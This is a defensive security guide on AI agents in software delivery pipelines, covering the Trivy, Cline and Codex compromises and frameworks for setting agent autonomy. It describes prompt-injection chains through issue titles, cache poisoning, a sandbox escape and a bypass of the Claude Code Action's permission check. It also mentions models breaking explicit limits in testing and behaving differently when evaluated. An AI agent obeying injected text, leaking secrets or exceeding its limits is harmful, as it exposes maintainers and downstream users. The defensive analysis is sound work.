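The damage at Trivy was much worse because the attacker obtained a personal access token, a long-lived credential that works from anywhere. Published accounts differ on when this happened. Sharma traces the theft to a pull request from hackerbot-claw. The pull request triggered a workflow that ran at 03:28 UTC on 28 February, and someone used the token to push a commit 19 minutes later.

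The maintainers' audit logs show that the token was stolen before hackerbot-claw opened the pull request usually blamed for the theft. According to their timeline, which Robert relays in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, a different account triggered the pipeline by opening a pull request just after midnight on 27 February. Someone was using the token without authorisation by 12:01 UTC that day, about 15 hours before hackerbot-claw's pull request. The maintainers suspect that one actor controlled both accounts because the logs show matching technical details, so the campaign may well be responsible for the theft. Both versions of events attribute the theft to a pwn request against a `pull_request_target` workflow.

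On 1 March, the attacker used the token to delete Trivy's releases and replace its repository with an empty one. The maintainers found no changes to the source code and restored the project that evening. They also replaced its credentials, but according to GitHub's advisory this took several days, during which an attacker with one working token could have copied the new secrets as they appeared. *20 Days Later*, by the security company BoostSecurity, argues instead that the project most likely never replaced the token of its bot account, which at least 33 workflows used.

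Someone still had access on 19 March and used it to publish the malicious Trivy release and move the tags. The release was available for about three hours, and the main action's tags pointed to malware for about twelve. Elastic, a software company, reports second-hand that the attack exposed 33,000 secrets on nearly 7,000 downstream machines. The malware's code contained the name of a criminal group, TeamPCP. Aqua Security considers it plausible that this group carried out the March attack but notes that the name could be a false flag.

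With short-lived credentials, a project doesn't have to store a publishing token that a thief could steal and use weeks later. Package registries call this trusted publishing, and it relies on OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for proving identity between services. The maintainers first tell the registry which repository and workflow may publish the package. When the release job runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement identifying its repository and workflow. The job presents the statement to the registry, which checks it against the maintainers' registration and returns a token that expires within minutes.

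The same exchange can replace other long-lived credentials. Datadog's workflows, for example, use it to obtain narrowly scoped GitHub tokens at run time instead of using personal access tokens.

This protection depends on the security of the release job, because anyone who can run code in that job or change its workflow file can also request a token. The payments library's maintainers therefore need branch protection and a release job without a cache in addition to trusted publishing, and they have to decide whether the deployment agent's job may request the token. They also have to revoke the library's old PyPI token, or a thief could keep using it.

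### Signed provenance and SLSA

Provenance is a signed record of which source and build process produced a package. If the payments library publishes provenance, a shop can confirm that a new version came from the library's own repository and release workflow, and reject one that an attacker uploaded from a laptop.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, defines levels for how far such a record can be trusted. Version 1.2, from November 2025, has two tracks. The build track covers how a project turns source code into a package, and the source track covers how changes get into the source code. A project can reach a different level on each track.

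| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists, but it may be incomplete or unsigned | The project keeps its source under version control |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | The project preserves its change history and records how each revision came about |
| 3 | The service isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from build steps | The hosting system continuously enforces the project's technical rules on protected branches |
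| 4 | (No such level) | Two trusted people must agree to every change on protected branches |

Build Level 3 includes some of the controls already described. It requires that each build run in a fresh environment and that no build be able to poison a cache another build uses. A pipeline that doesn't meet these requirements can put a valid signature on a package that contains an attacker's code.

Provenance also blocks a malicious package only if the registry or installer refuses packages without valid provenance. In February 2026, a thief published version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program without it. StepSecurity found that earlier versions had provenance and that someone had uploaded this one by hand from a user account. The missing provenance was a useful warning, but the registry still offered the package and users still installed it.

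### The Cline compromise, link by link

On 21 December 2025, the maintainers of the coding tool Cline added an agent to triage new issues. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. The workflow's GitHub permissions let it read the repository and write to issues, but not push code. The only secret directly exposed to the agent was the key for Anthropic's model.

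The cache connected this job to the publishing tokens. The table sets out the full chain, following Rizwan and adnanthekhan.

| Link | New or old | Ordinary control that would have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker opens an issue with instructions in its title, and the workflow pastes the title into the agent's prompt | New | Allow only people with write access to start the workflow |
| The agent installs a package from the attacker's fork, and the package's install script runs the attacker's code | Old trick, new way to trigger it | Give no shell to a job that reads strangers' text |
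| The code pushes the real entries out of the shared cache and plants poisoned ones | Old | Separate the caches of low-trust and release jobs |
| The nightly release job restores the poisoned entries, and the attacker's code steals the publishing tokens | Old | Use no cache in release jobs, and store no publishing tokens |
| Cline tries to revoke the stolen tokens but deletes the wrong npm token | Old | Use short-lived credentials, which expire by themselves |
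| Someone publishes a package with the token that still works | Old | Accept releases only from the project's own release workflow |

Prompt injection is the only completely new technique in the chain. The second step relies on a malicious install script, which attackers have used for years, but here a model started the installation. The installer ran the script automatically, so the model could not inspect it first. The later steps would have worked just as well if the attacker had got into the triage job through an ordinary script injection.

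The first link is also the least certain part of the real attack. Khan tested the injection only in his own mirror of the repository, not against Cline's live pipeline, and Claude ran his code in every attempt. Several of Cline's nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February failed in a way characteristic of Khan's publicly available attack tool, so someone else apparently poisoned the live caches. Khan considers the triage workflow the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. Wang and colleagues treat an injected issue as the first step of the compromise, which is probably right but unproven.

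Cline kept separate workflows for nightly and production releases, and it told Khan that production releases required a maintainer's approval. This separation failed because a token stolen from the nightly job could also publish a production release. Two of the registries that distribute Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher, not to one extension, and the same publisher released both versions. On npm, the nightly and production versions of the command-line program shared a package. The thief didn't need anyone's approval because the upload bypassed Cline's workflow. Khan recommends publishing nightly versions under a separate identity and package name.

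The stolen npm token stayed active because of a mistake in the clean-up. Khan had reported the flaw on 1 January and got no useful response until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials. It checked npm's token page, which showed no active tokens but didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to hold working Cline credentials, and he passed the warning on. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

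At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0. The only addition was an install script that put OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project, on the user's machine. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. The harm was small only because the thief chose a harmless addition, since the same token could have delivered malware to everyone who installed that version.

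Cline may already have been using trusted publishing. Plate (2026), who analysed the package for the security company Endor Labs, writes that the attacker apparently used a long-lived token to bypass it. StepSecurity's evidence from the npm registry supports this, but Rizwan presents provenance as included in Cline's releases from version 2.4.0 onwards. If Plate is right, the project had adopted the safer method but left the old one enabled, so the thief could use either.

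Cline has since removed its triage agents, stopped using caches in workflows with publishing credentials, and made trusted publishing the only way to release its npm package. It also now tests revoked credentials to confirm that they no longer work. The changes to caching and publishing would have protected the npm package even if the prompt injection had succeeded, but not the Anthropic key, which the triage job held.

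### A similar chain in the Codex repository

On 11 November 2026, Worty and Madder, two researchers at the security company Depi, published *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, which describes a similar attack on OpenAI's Codex repository. The attack started with the repository's issue labeller, the workflow that put a stranger's issue into the agent's prompt. A prompt injection let the researchers run code inside the agent's sandbox, which is meant to restrict what the agent's commands can reach.

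Cline's attacker would have faced no such barrier. Worty and Madder report that they escaped through debugging channels that another program had left open in the machine's temporary folder. They could also use these channels to read secrets from that program's memory. They then turned to cache poisoning to get from the labelling job towards the release of OpenAI's official npm package for Codex, which developers download millions of times a month.

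The researchers claim the flaw gave them control of the package's publishing pipeline. They describe a poisoned release only as something a real attacker could have achieved, and elsewhere call the chain a "potential path" to compromising the package. Their control of the live pipeline is therefore less certain than the danger they describe. OpenAI allowed them to publish the research, but that doesn't mean it confirmed each step.

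A project shouldn't count on a sandbox to keep a labelling agent away from its releases. If the release job restores no cache, the agent can't reach a release through the cache, even if the sandbox fails.

### Where provenance stops

The Trivy attacker released malicious software in two ways, and provenance helps much more against one than the other. On 22 March, the attacker used stolen credentials to upload container images (packaged copies of Trivy) directly to Docker Hub, with no matching release in Trivy's repository. Those images couldn't have carried genuine provenance from Trivy's pipeline, so a user who required it would have rejected them.

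Three days earlier, according to GitHub's advisory, the attacker had created a version tag that started Trivy's own release process, which built the malicious program and distributed it through the project's usual channels. A provenance record for that build could have correctly named Trivy's repository and release workflow. The maintainers' instructions for older releases have users check the signature's date as well as its validity, to confirm that the project signed the release before the attack.

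The source track could have helped here, because the malicious code never reached Trivy's main branch. A rule allowing releases only from reviewed changes on that branch would have excluded it.

A bad decision by an agent can pass even that check. Suppose the payments library's review agent accepts the story about the fraud-detection service and approves the change that copies card numbers. The project merges the change under its normal rules, the deployment agent decides to publish, and the release workflow builds the package on a fresh runner without a cache. The provenance correctly identifies the repository, the commit and the workflow. If the project also requires two people to approve each change, the record can show that they approved it, but not whether they noticed what the code does. A shop that checks all of this will find no problem and will install a library that leaks its customers'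 card numbers.

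## Choosing a framework and setting the agent's autonomy

The payments library's provenance can show that the review agent approved a change, but not whether the agent should have had the power to approve it. The maintainers have to decide that before they turn the agent on, and a security framework can help them do so consistently and explain the decision to customers. None of the main frameworks specifically covers agents in delivery pipelines, so a team has to combine guidance on pipelines with guidance on agents, then decide how much each agent may do alone.

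### The baseline for software and pipelines

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) for anyone who produces or buys software. Version 1.1, from 2022, has four groups of practices: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. Each practice describes a result, such as protecting code from unauthorised access, and the team chooses the method. For the payments library, one method would be branch protection.

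The SSDF is not binding by itself, although a customer can require it in a contract. It has no specific rules for pull-request triggers, shared caches or agents. NIST's AI supplement, SP 800-218A, identifies the security-critical parts of a model and good practices for securing them, according to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*. That mainly helps companies that build models, so it is less useful for the payments library, which uses someone else's model.

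A list from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes free security guidance, is closer to the maintainers' daily work. OWASP based its ten main CI/CD risks on an analysis of hundreds of pipeline environments, discussions with experts, and published incidents:

1. Insufficient flow control: one person or program can get code released without anyone else's review.
2. Inadequate identity and access management: accounts have more access than they need, or nobody removes old ones.
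3. Dependency chain abuse: the build fetches a malicious package.
4. Poisoned pipeline execution: an attacker gets the pipeline to run their commands, as in a pwn request.
5. Insufficient pipeline-based access controls: a job can reach secrets or systems that its task doesn't require.
6. Insufficient credential hygiene: secrets last too long, or too many jobs share them.
7. Insecure system configuration: the pipeline's own software is outdated or has unsafe settings.
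8. Ungoverned use of third-party services: outside apps have access to the code and nobody keeps track of them.
9. Improper artifact integrity validation: nobody checks that a file is the one the pipeline built.
10. Insufficient logging and visibility: the team can't reconstruct what happened.

This list is also voluntary, and it has no separate entry for agents, though its existing entries sometimes cover them. *Top 10 CI/CD Security Risks*, the white paper behind the list, calls for controls that stop any "single entity (human or application)" from pushing code through the pipeline without strict reviews and approvals. The deployment agent is an application, so the rule applies to it unchanged. The rule is less helpful with the review agent, whose approval could formally satisfy it even if an attacker had manipulated the agent into approving.

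### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, six government agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published joint guidance on AI agents. The agencies were CISA (the US cyber security agency), the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), addresses governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that design, develop, deploy or operate agents built on language models.

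The agencies sort the risks into five categories. In the payments library, they could look like this:

- Privilege: the deployment agent's credential can also delete old releases, which its task doesn't require.
- Design and configuration: the maintainers add a third-party plugin without checking what it can access.
- Behaviour: the deployment agent has the goal of keeping error reports low, so it holds back every update.
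- Structural: the deployment agent trusts the review agent's approval, so one mistake passes through both.
- Accountability: after a bad release, nobody can tell from the logs which agent's decision caused it.

The categories overlap. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an update agent broad write access to its devices. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The agencies classify this under behaviour, but narrower permissions would have prevented it.

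Their central advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" before efficiency. In the payments library, actions that look equally easy for an agent differ in how reversible they are. A maintainer can remove a wrong label in seconds. She can withdraw a bad release from PyPI, but not from the shops that have already installed it, and nobody can recall card numbers it has sent to an attacker.

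The agencies also recommend that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval. They suggest expanding autonomy in stages and evaluating the agent continuously to decide when to widen or withdraw its access. For moderate-stakes actions, they suggest requiring approval from several agents, and for high-stakes actions, from a human as well. In code review, approval from several agents is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because an explanation that fools one agent may fool another that runs the same model.

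Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis, counts more than 100 recommendations in the guidance and notes that it doesn't have the force of law but may influence regulators and industry standards. That is a lot for a small open-source project, and the recommendations still lack detail on pipeline issues such as fork pull requests and shared caches, so a team that adopts the guidance still needs the pipeline controls. An appendix lists ordinary security measures that should be in place before any agent is deployed, and refers to the SSDF and SLSA for secure development.

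### OWASP's list for agents

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, for people who build, defend or make decisions about agents. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), lists reviewers from NIST, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Alan Turing Institute. Following the list is voluntary.

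For each risk, the table gives an example from the payments library and the nearest entry in OWASP's CI/CD list. The matches are approximate and are not OWASP's own.

| Agentic risk | In the payments library | Nearest CI/CD risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | An issue tells the triage agent to post a link to a fake update | Poisoned pipeline execution |
| 2. Tool misuse | The triage agent applies a label that other workflows treat as approval | Pipeline-based access controls |
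| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Someone uses the deployment agent's credential for another task | Identity management; credential hygiene |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An agent loads a poisoned plugin while it runs | Dependency chain abuse; third-party services |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | An agent installs a package whose install script belongs to an attacker | Poisoned pipeline execution |
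| 6. Memory and context poisoning | A false claim from an old issue stays in notes that the agent rereads | Artifact integrity validation |
| 7. Insecure communication between agents | Someone forges the review agent's message to the deployment agent | Artifact integrity validation |
| 8. Cascading failures | A wrong approval leads to a bad release and then a bad rollback | Flow control |
| 9. Exploitation of human trust | A maintainer merges a change because the agent's summary sounds confident | None |
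| 10. Rogue agents | The deployment agent publishes a version nobody wanted | None, though flow control limits the damage |

Most risks on the agentic list therefore extend ones that a pipeline team already manages. The exceptions are those in which an agent misleads the person supervising it or acts without instructions. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that none of the ten risks is theoretical, but they name no incident in their announcement for four of them: privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures and exploitation of human trust.

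According to Aikido, the list also introduces the principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The older principle of least privilege limits what the triage agent's token can do. Under least agency, the maintainers would also consider whether a script might be good enough for labelling. The Five Eyes agencies similarly advise organisations to look at alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. However, the principle doesn't specify how much autonomy is safe.

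### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST may eventually offer more exact requirements. Many organisations already use its SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting controls, modifying them, adding guidance and filling in values that the catalogue leaves open. An overlay for agents could, for example, specify how the general control on least privilege applies to an agent's tokens.

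No NIST control overlay for AI agents exists yet. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed use cases, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. NIST issued a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline in January 2026, but the outline covers predictive AI, such as systems that screen credit applications. The agent use cases were still proposals on 20 October 2026, when NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's name, as an executive order required.

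### Choosing a combination

The frameworks cover different parts of the work of deploying an agent safely.

| Task | SSDF | OWASP CI/CD list | Five Eyes guidance | OWASP agentic list | NIST agent overlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the agent's risks | General threat modelling | Pipeline risks only | Five categories with scenarios | Ten risks | Use cases proposed |
| Put ordinary controls in place | Main subject | Main subject | Appendix of prerequisites | In part | None yet |
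| Set autonomy | No | Only through required reviews | Low-risk tasks first, then gradual increases | Least agency | None yet |
| Limit the agent | General access control | Access and credentials for jobs | Detailed, but not for pipelines | Mitigations for the listed risks | None yet |
| Test the limits | Code review and software testing | Little | Attack exercises and attempts to bypass safeguards | Risks to test for | None yet |
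| Prepare for failure | Response to vulnerabilities | Logging | Monitoring, rollback and incident plans | Cascading failures and rogue agents | None yet |

The payments library's maintainers can sensibly use OWASP's CI/CD list for the pipeline and the Five Eyes guidance to decide what the agents may do. They can use OWASP's agentic list as a checklist when considering possible attacks. Mapping their work to the SSDF is worth the paperwork if a customer asks for it. Waiting for NIST's agent overlays makes little sense, because the agents are already running and NIST has not published a draft.

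### Tiers and levels of autonomy

The Five Eyes agencies want autonomy to grow in stages but don't define the stages. Two papers define stages for software delivery. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes four trust tiers. *Governance Models for Agentic Software Delivery* (Kagai, 2026) proposes five levels, the lowest of which is a pipeline with no agent.

| What the system may do | Baqar and colleagues | Kagai |
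|---|---|---|
| Run a fixed sequence | – | Level 0, deterministic pipeline |
| Restart or retry after known failures | – | Level 1, assisted remediation |
| Recommend only | T0, observational | – |
| Act after a person approves | T1, approval-gated | Level 2, supervised autonomy |
| Act alone within set limits | T2, narrow autonomy | Level 3, bounded delivery |
| Act throughout a release, or across several services | T3, conditional full autonomy | Level 4, adaptive orchestration |

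A team should assign autonomy levels to actions rather than to whole agents. Kagai points out that the same agent may be safe when it adjusts how many users get a new version and dangerous when it changes a database's structure. He suggests commitments such as Level 3 for routine releases and Level 2 for database changes.

Baqar and colleagues also give conditions for promotion. An agent moves from T0 to T1 after reaching 85% accuracy over 30 recommendations, and from T1 to T2 after humans have agreed with 90% of 50 proposed actions. To reach T3, it needs a 95% success rate and no policy violations over 100 deployments.

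These samples are too small for high-stakes deployments. An agent that is right three times out of four has about a 10% chance of getting at least 26 of 30 recommendations right, which is enough for T1. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of deployments has about a 37% chance of a clean record over 100, and a clean record rules out only violation rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. The success criterion also allows five failed deployments in 100, which might be acceptable for a website that can switch back at once but not for a payments library. A maintainer who approves everything without reading it also gives the agent a perfect agreement score.

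A larger sample would make the estimates more precise, but only for routine work. An attacker chooses the input, and the worst input may not occur in 1,000 ordinary releases.

### Writing the limits as rules

An agent at T2 needs limits that a program can enforce. Policy as code means writing these limits in a machine-readable file, so that a separate program can check each action against them before it runs. Baqar and colleagues use Open Policy Agent, a common open-source tool for this. Many of their rules concern canary releases, in which a new version goes to a small share of users first. The agent submits each proposed action in a structured record with its evidence, reasoning and a confidence score. The policy program then allows the action, refuses it or requires human approval.

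Some of their rules are hard limits. The pipeline must never deploy software with a known critical vulnerability, and it must not extend a canary release if the error rate exceeds the old version's by more than 2%. Other rules depend on the agent's confidence. For example, the agent may roll back a canary release by itself if its confidence is above 0.8.

The hard limits are much better protection than the confidence threshold, because the agent produces the confidence score. An attacker who can influence the agent's decision may also be able to influence the score, and a model can be confidently wrong without an attacker. The paper's sample code checks confidence before it checks the hard limits, so a canary release that breaks a hard limit would wait for a person whenever the score was below the threshold, although the program already had enough information to roll it back.

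Another weakness of the paper's sample workflow is that it runs the tests, the agent, the policy check and the resulting action in one job. If the payments library used this workflow on a stranger's pull request, the stranger's test code could change the policy file before the check read it. The policy check has to run somewhere that neither the agent nor the code under test can alter.

Kagai builds this separation into his design. A planning agent proposes steps and how to undo them, and an independent policy engine approves them, rejects them or passes them to a human. Other agents carry out only the approved steps. A verifier monitors the live system and pauses the release if the system crosses a limit, and humans can stop everything at any time.

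His limits, which he calls invariants, cover security, cost, reliability, compliance and blast radius (how much a single failure can affect). In his example of an online shop's payment service during a sale, at least 99.5% of transactions must succeed, and no more than 5% of traffic may reach the new version without human review. These limits would catch a release that breaks payments, but they could easily miss the change that copies card numbers, since every payment would still go through and the fault wouldn't be on any list of known vulnerabilities.

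### What evidence the two papers offer

Baqar and colleagues report an eight-week trial on a web service. The agent spent two weeks at T0, two at T1 and four at T2, so the trial offers no evidence about T3. They describe the results as "production-like but anonymized/simulated", and the figures in their table differ from those in their text. The time from a code change to its release fell from 4.8 to 3.6 hours in the table but from 5.2 to 3.4 in the text. Recovery time after failures fell from 65 to 48 minutes in one and from 72 to 41 in the other.

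Humans overrode 12.6% or 14.3% of the agent's decisions, depending on which figure is right. Both are hard to reconcile with the 90% agreement the agent needed for T2, unless most of the disagreements came at other stages. The policy rules blocked one violation according to the table but none according to the text. The authors take the absence of blocked violations as a sign that the guardrails are robust, but it could equally mean that nothing tested them. The paper reports no results from attacks on the agent.

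Kagai's paper is a concept paper that has not been peer reviewed and reports no experiment. He promises that every autonomous action will remain reversible within a set time, but he lists rolling back a service that has already processed live payments as an unsolved problem. His levels provide useful terms for deciding who may do what. Neither paper shows that an agent at a given tier is safe.

Both papers also assume a service that the team operates, where it can send 2% of the traffic to a new version and switch back. The payments library is a package, and any shop can install a normal release once it is on PyPI. The closest substitute for a partial rollout is a pre-release version, which Python's standard installer ignores unless a user asks for it. The maintainers get a small group of willing testers this way but can't undo an installation on a tester's machine.

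### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A team can spot many dangerous designs without any statistics. In June 2025 Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", described what he calls the lethal trifecta, in which an agent can access private data, read untrusted content, and send data out. A stranger can then steal the data by putting instructions in the untrusted content telling the agent what to fetch and where to send it. Removing any one of these three abilities blocks the theft.

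The security company Invariant Labs had demonstrated such a theft on GitHub the month before. A malicious issue in a public repository got an agent to copy information from its user's private repositories into a public pull request.

In a pipeline, private data includes the job's secrets, even if all the code is public. An agent can send data out through a public comment, so the trifecta remains if a maintainer blocks the agent's network access but lets it post comments. The trifecta test covers only data theft. An attacker who wants the review agent to approve bad code doesn't need any private data.

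Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, also covers harmful actions. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, the agent should work only under supervision, such as human approval of its actions.

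An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. With only A and C, the triage agent could still post a link to a fake update under the project's name. Willison objected when Meta's diagram labelled this pair "safe", and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". An agent with only B and C reads nothing from strangers, but it could still publish a version nobody wanted.

The rule also applies to one session at a time, but an attack can pass through several, as Cline's shared cache allowed. Each of the payments library's agents could satisfy the rule on its own, and a stranger's text could still influence the review agent, whose approval would then trigger a release. The maintainers need to apply the rule to the whole path from an issue or pull request to PyPI.

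### Decisions for the three agents

The table shows the maximum autonomy each action should have at first, using the tiers of Baqar and colleagues. The letters show which of Meta's properties the agent would have if it could take the action alone.

| Agent | Action | Properties | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Apply labels | A, C | T2, from a fixed list |
| Triage | Post replies | A, C | T1, a maintainer approves each reply |
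| Review | Report problems in a pull request | A, C | T2, comments on that pull request only |
| Review | Approve a change | A, B, C | T0, its opinion doesn't count as an approval |
| Deployment | Pause a release before publication | A, C | T2 |
| Deployment | Publish or withdraw a release | A, B, C | T1, a maintainer approves each time |

The triage agent can label issues without approval because a wrong label is easy to remove. The list of labels it may use must exclude any that start another workflow or stand for a maintainer's approval. Replies need more care, since users may follow a link or a command that appears to come from the project. If approving every reply takes too long, the maintainers can let the agent choose from a few prepared answers. This assumes that the agent can't read any secrets, including the key for the model it runs on.

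The review agent has all three properties if it can approve changes, because its approval can let a change into the main branch. If a maintainer had to confirm each approval, they would end up doing the review anyway, so it is simpler to treat the agent's opinion as advice. The project can give the agent's objections more force than its approvals by holding the merge when it reports a serious problem, until a maintainer has looked. An attacker could abuse this to delay a good change, but that does much less harm than merging a bad one.

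The deployment agent can gather the test results, recommend a version and write the release notes, but a maintainer should approve the release before a fixed job that doesn't use a model uploads it. The agent then doesn't need the PyPI token.

Withdrawing a release can be unsafe, because an attacker could flood the project with false error reports until the agent withdrew a security fix. The maintainers could later move withdrawals to T2 if only the project's own tests could trigger them. Pausing an unpublished release can also delay a security fix, but a maintainer can lift the pause at any time.

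### Whether strict limits are premature

Baqar and colleagues consider human decisions a major source of delay in software delivery. They estimate that decisions such as interpreting unclear test failures can lengthen the time a change takes to reach users by up to 30%, and mention a case in which manual work delayed a rollback by two hours. Such delays also affect security, because users remain exposed while a finished fix waits for approval. Approval may add little protection if a busy maintainer stops reading what she approves.

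A related objection is that the Five Eyes agencies ask too much of ordinary software teams. Their guidance emphasises critical infrastructure and defence, and a rule that suits a power grid may be excessive for an agent that labels issues. Mayer Brown advises companies to weigh the recommendations against business priorities, the pace of innovation and their tolerance for risk. Even the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which co-wrote the guidance, is fairly encouraging in a commentary that New Business reposted. It supports "responsible, thoughtful, and scalable adoption" and advises organisations to start small and plan for failure.

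Other advice treats strict limits as the minimum. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) followed up the joint guidance with advice that includes live monitoring and ways to halt an agent. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the directorate wants autonomy to increase only as confidence and assurance measures mature. A good test result isn't enough for the agencies. In the joint guidance, they write that models may behave differently during evaluations, and that gaps in current methods make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". If that is right, no team can yet show that its agent qualifies for T3.

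The disagreement depends partly on whether an agent that behaves well in routine work will also behave well under attack. The evidence so far suggests that routine behaviour is a weak predictor. GPT-6 Astra sometimes broke explicit limits in testing, and the models that refused hackerbot-claw's injections faced only a few attempts by one attacker.

The burden of strict limits varies more than either side acknowledges in its general arguments. A web service that deploys three times a day needs about 90 approvals a month, and a two-hour wait for a rollback can hurt thousands of users. The payments library might publish twice a month, so approving releases takes its maintainers a few minutes. They have little reason to let even a very reliable agent publish alone, but good reason to let it label issues without approval, even if it makes mistakes every week.

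## Controlling who starts the agent and what it takes as instructions

A triage agent that may label issues without approval still needs a rule about whose issues can start it. Ordinary pipelines usually have looser rules about who can start a job, often with good reason, because a stranger's pull request that starts a test job without secrets uses only a few minutes of machine time. An agent, however, costs money on every run, needs at least one secret, the API key for its model, and may act on what the stranger wrote. The maintainers also have to control which files the agent loads as their instructions, because one sentence in such a file can change what the agent does.

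### Who may start the agent

The payments library has four realistic options, and the stricter ones also shut out or delay some of the people the agent is meant to help.

| Who may start the agent | Cost to outsiders | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | None | A free account |
| Past contributors | Newcomers wait for a person | One accepted contribution, or a stolen account that has one |
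| People with write access | No service unless a maintainer starts the agent for them | Text that a maintainer later asks the agent to read |
| Anyone, once a maintainer approves the run | A delay each time | Text that looks harmless to the maintainer |

Trusting past contributors is a weak filter because an attacker can correct a typo one month and attack the next, much as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulation. The rule also excludes many of the library's users, since a shop owner who reports a failed checkout may never have written code for the project.

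By default, only people with write access to the repository can start Anthropic's Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex Action. Most of the AI actions that Wang and colleagues examined don't offer this control. According to OpenAI's guide *Security*, a project can also let named users and bots start the Codex Action, but it must list each custom bot individually because the bot setting doesn't accept wildcards.

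Under this rule, an outsider's issue gets no labels until a maintainer steps in, for example by posting a comment that starts the agent. The maintainer has write access, so the check passes, but the agent still reads the outsider's text. The rule limits how many attempts an attacker gets more than it limits what the agent reads. Limiting attempts is useful because an injection that rarely works needs many of them.

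Approving each run has a similar gap, because the agent reads hidden comments that a maintainer can see only in the issue's raw text. The approval also has to apply to a fixed version of the text. Otherwise an attacker can submit a harmless issue, wait for approval and then edit it.

GitHub Agentic Workflows blocks all forks by default in workflows triggered by `pull_request`, according to GitHub Next's *Security Best Practices*. The guide, from GitHub's research group, describes the product as a research demonstrator. The tool that generates the workflow adds a condition that lets the agent run only if the change comes from a repository with the same ID as the project's. Renaming a repository doesn't affect this check. A maintainer can allow forks from a particular organisation, or all forks.

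For issues, pushes and pull requests, the product also checks at run time that whoever caused the event is an administrator, a maintainer or someone with write access, and cancels the run if not. GitHub Next describes letting anyone trigger a run in a public repository as high risk. For critical operations, a team can require a person's approval before the run begins.

The role check doesn't apply to scheduled runs, which the guide classes as safe. Strangers can't choose when these runs start, but a triage agent that runs every night still reads whatever strangers posted during the day, so it can take in text that the role check would have kept out.

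### The Claude Code Action flaw

For a time, the Claude Code Action did not correctly enforce its write-access rule. In *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026), RyotaK, a researcher at the security company GMO Flatt Security, describes how he got around it. He reported the flaw to Anthropic in January 2026 and published it in June.

The action checked whether the account behind an event could write to the repository, but it let every GitHub App through regardless of its permissions. A GitHub App is an integration that acts under its own account, as many bots do. Anyone can create an app, install it on their own repository, and use it to open an issue in any public repository, even one whose administrators never installed the app. The action then treated the issue as coming from a trusted account.

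In the mode where people call the agent by mentioning it, the action also required the account to belong to a human. Its other mode, which runs a prompt that the maintainers wrote in advance, lacked this second check. Projects use that mode for automatic triage.

RyotaK demonstrates the consequences with the triage workflow in Anthropic's Claude Code repository. An issue disguised as an error message could get the agent to run commands, read the secrets in the job's environment and copy them into the issue, where the attacker could collect them. The secrets included the credentials the job uses to request its signed OIDC statement, which Anthropic's server exchanges for a token that can write to the repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflows. Short-lived credentials didn't help, because the attacker could request a new one.

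The action's own repository ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached the projects that use it. A project that had pinned the action to a full commit hash would have kept running the old code, though that code contained the faulty check. RyotaK's claim that every project using the action would have been compromised is therefore slightly too strong.

He also found a weakness that didn't depend on the faulty check. Anthropic's example triage workflow let any user start the agent. The documentation described this setting as a significant security risk, suitable only for jobs with extremely limited permissions, such as issue labelling. But the labelling job's token could edit other people's issues, the job held the project's Anthropic key, and the action published a public summary of each run.

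An attacker could combine these weaknesses to take over a repository. They would first open an issue that got the agent to reveal the job's token in the public summary. Then they would wait for someone with write access to ask Claude for help in an issue, which would start a more powerful workflow, and use the token to edit that issue before the agent read it. The edited issue would still pass the permission check because a trusted person had opened it.

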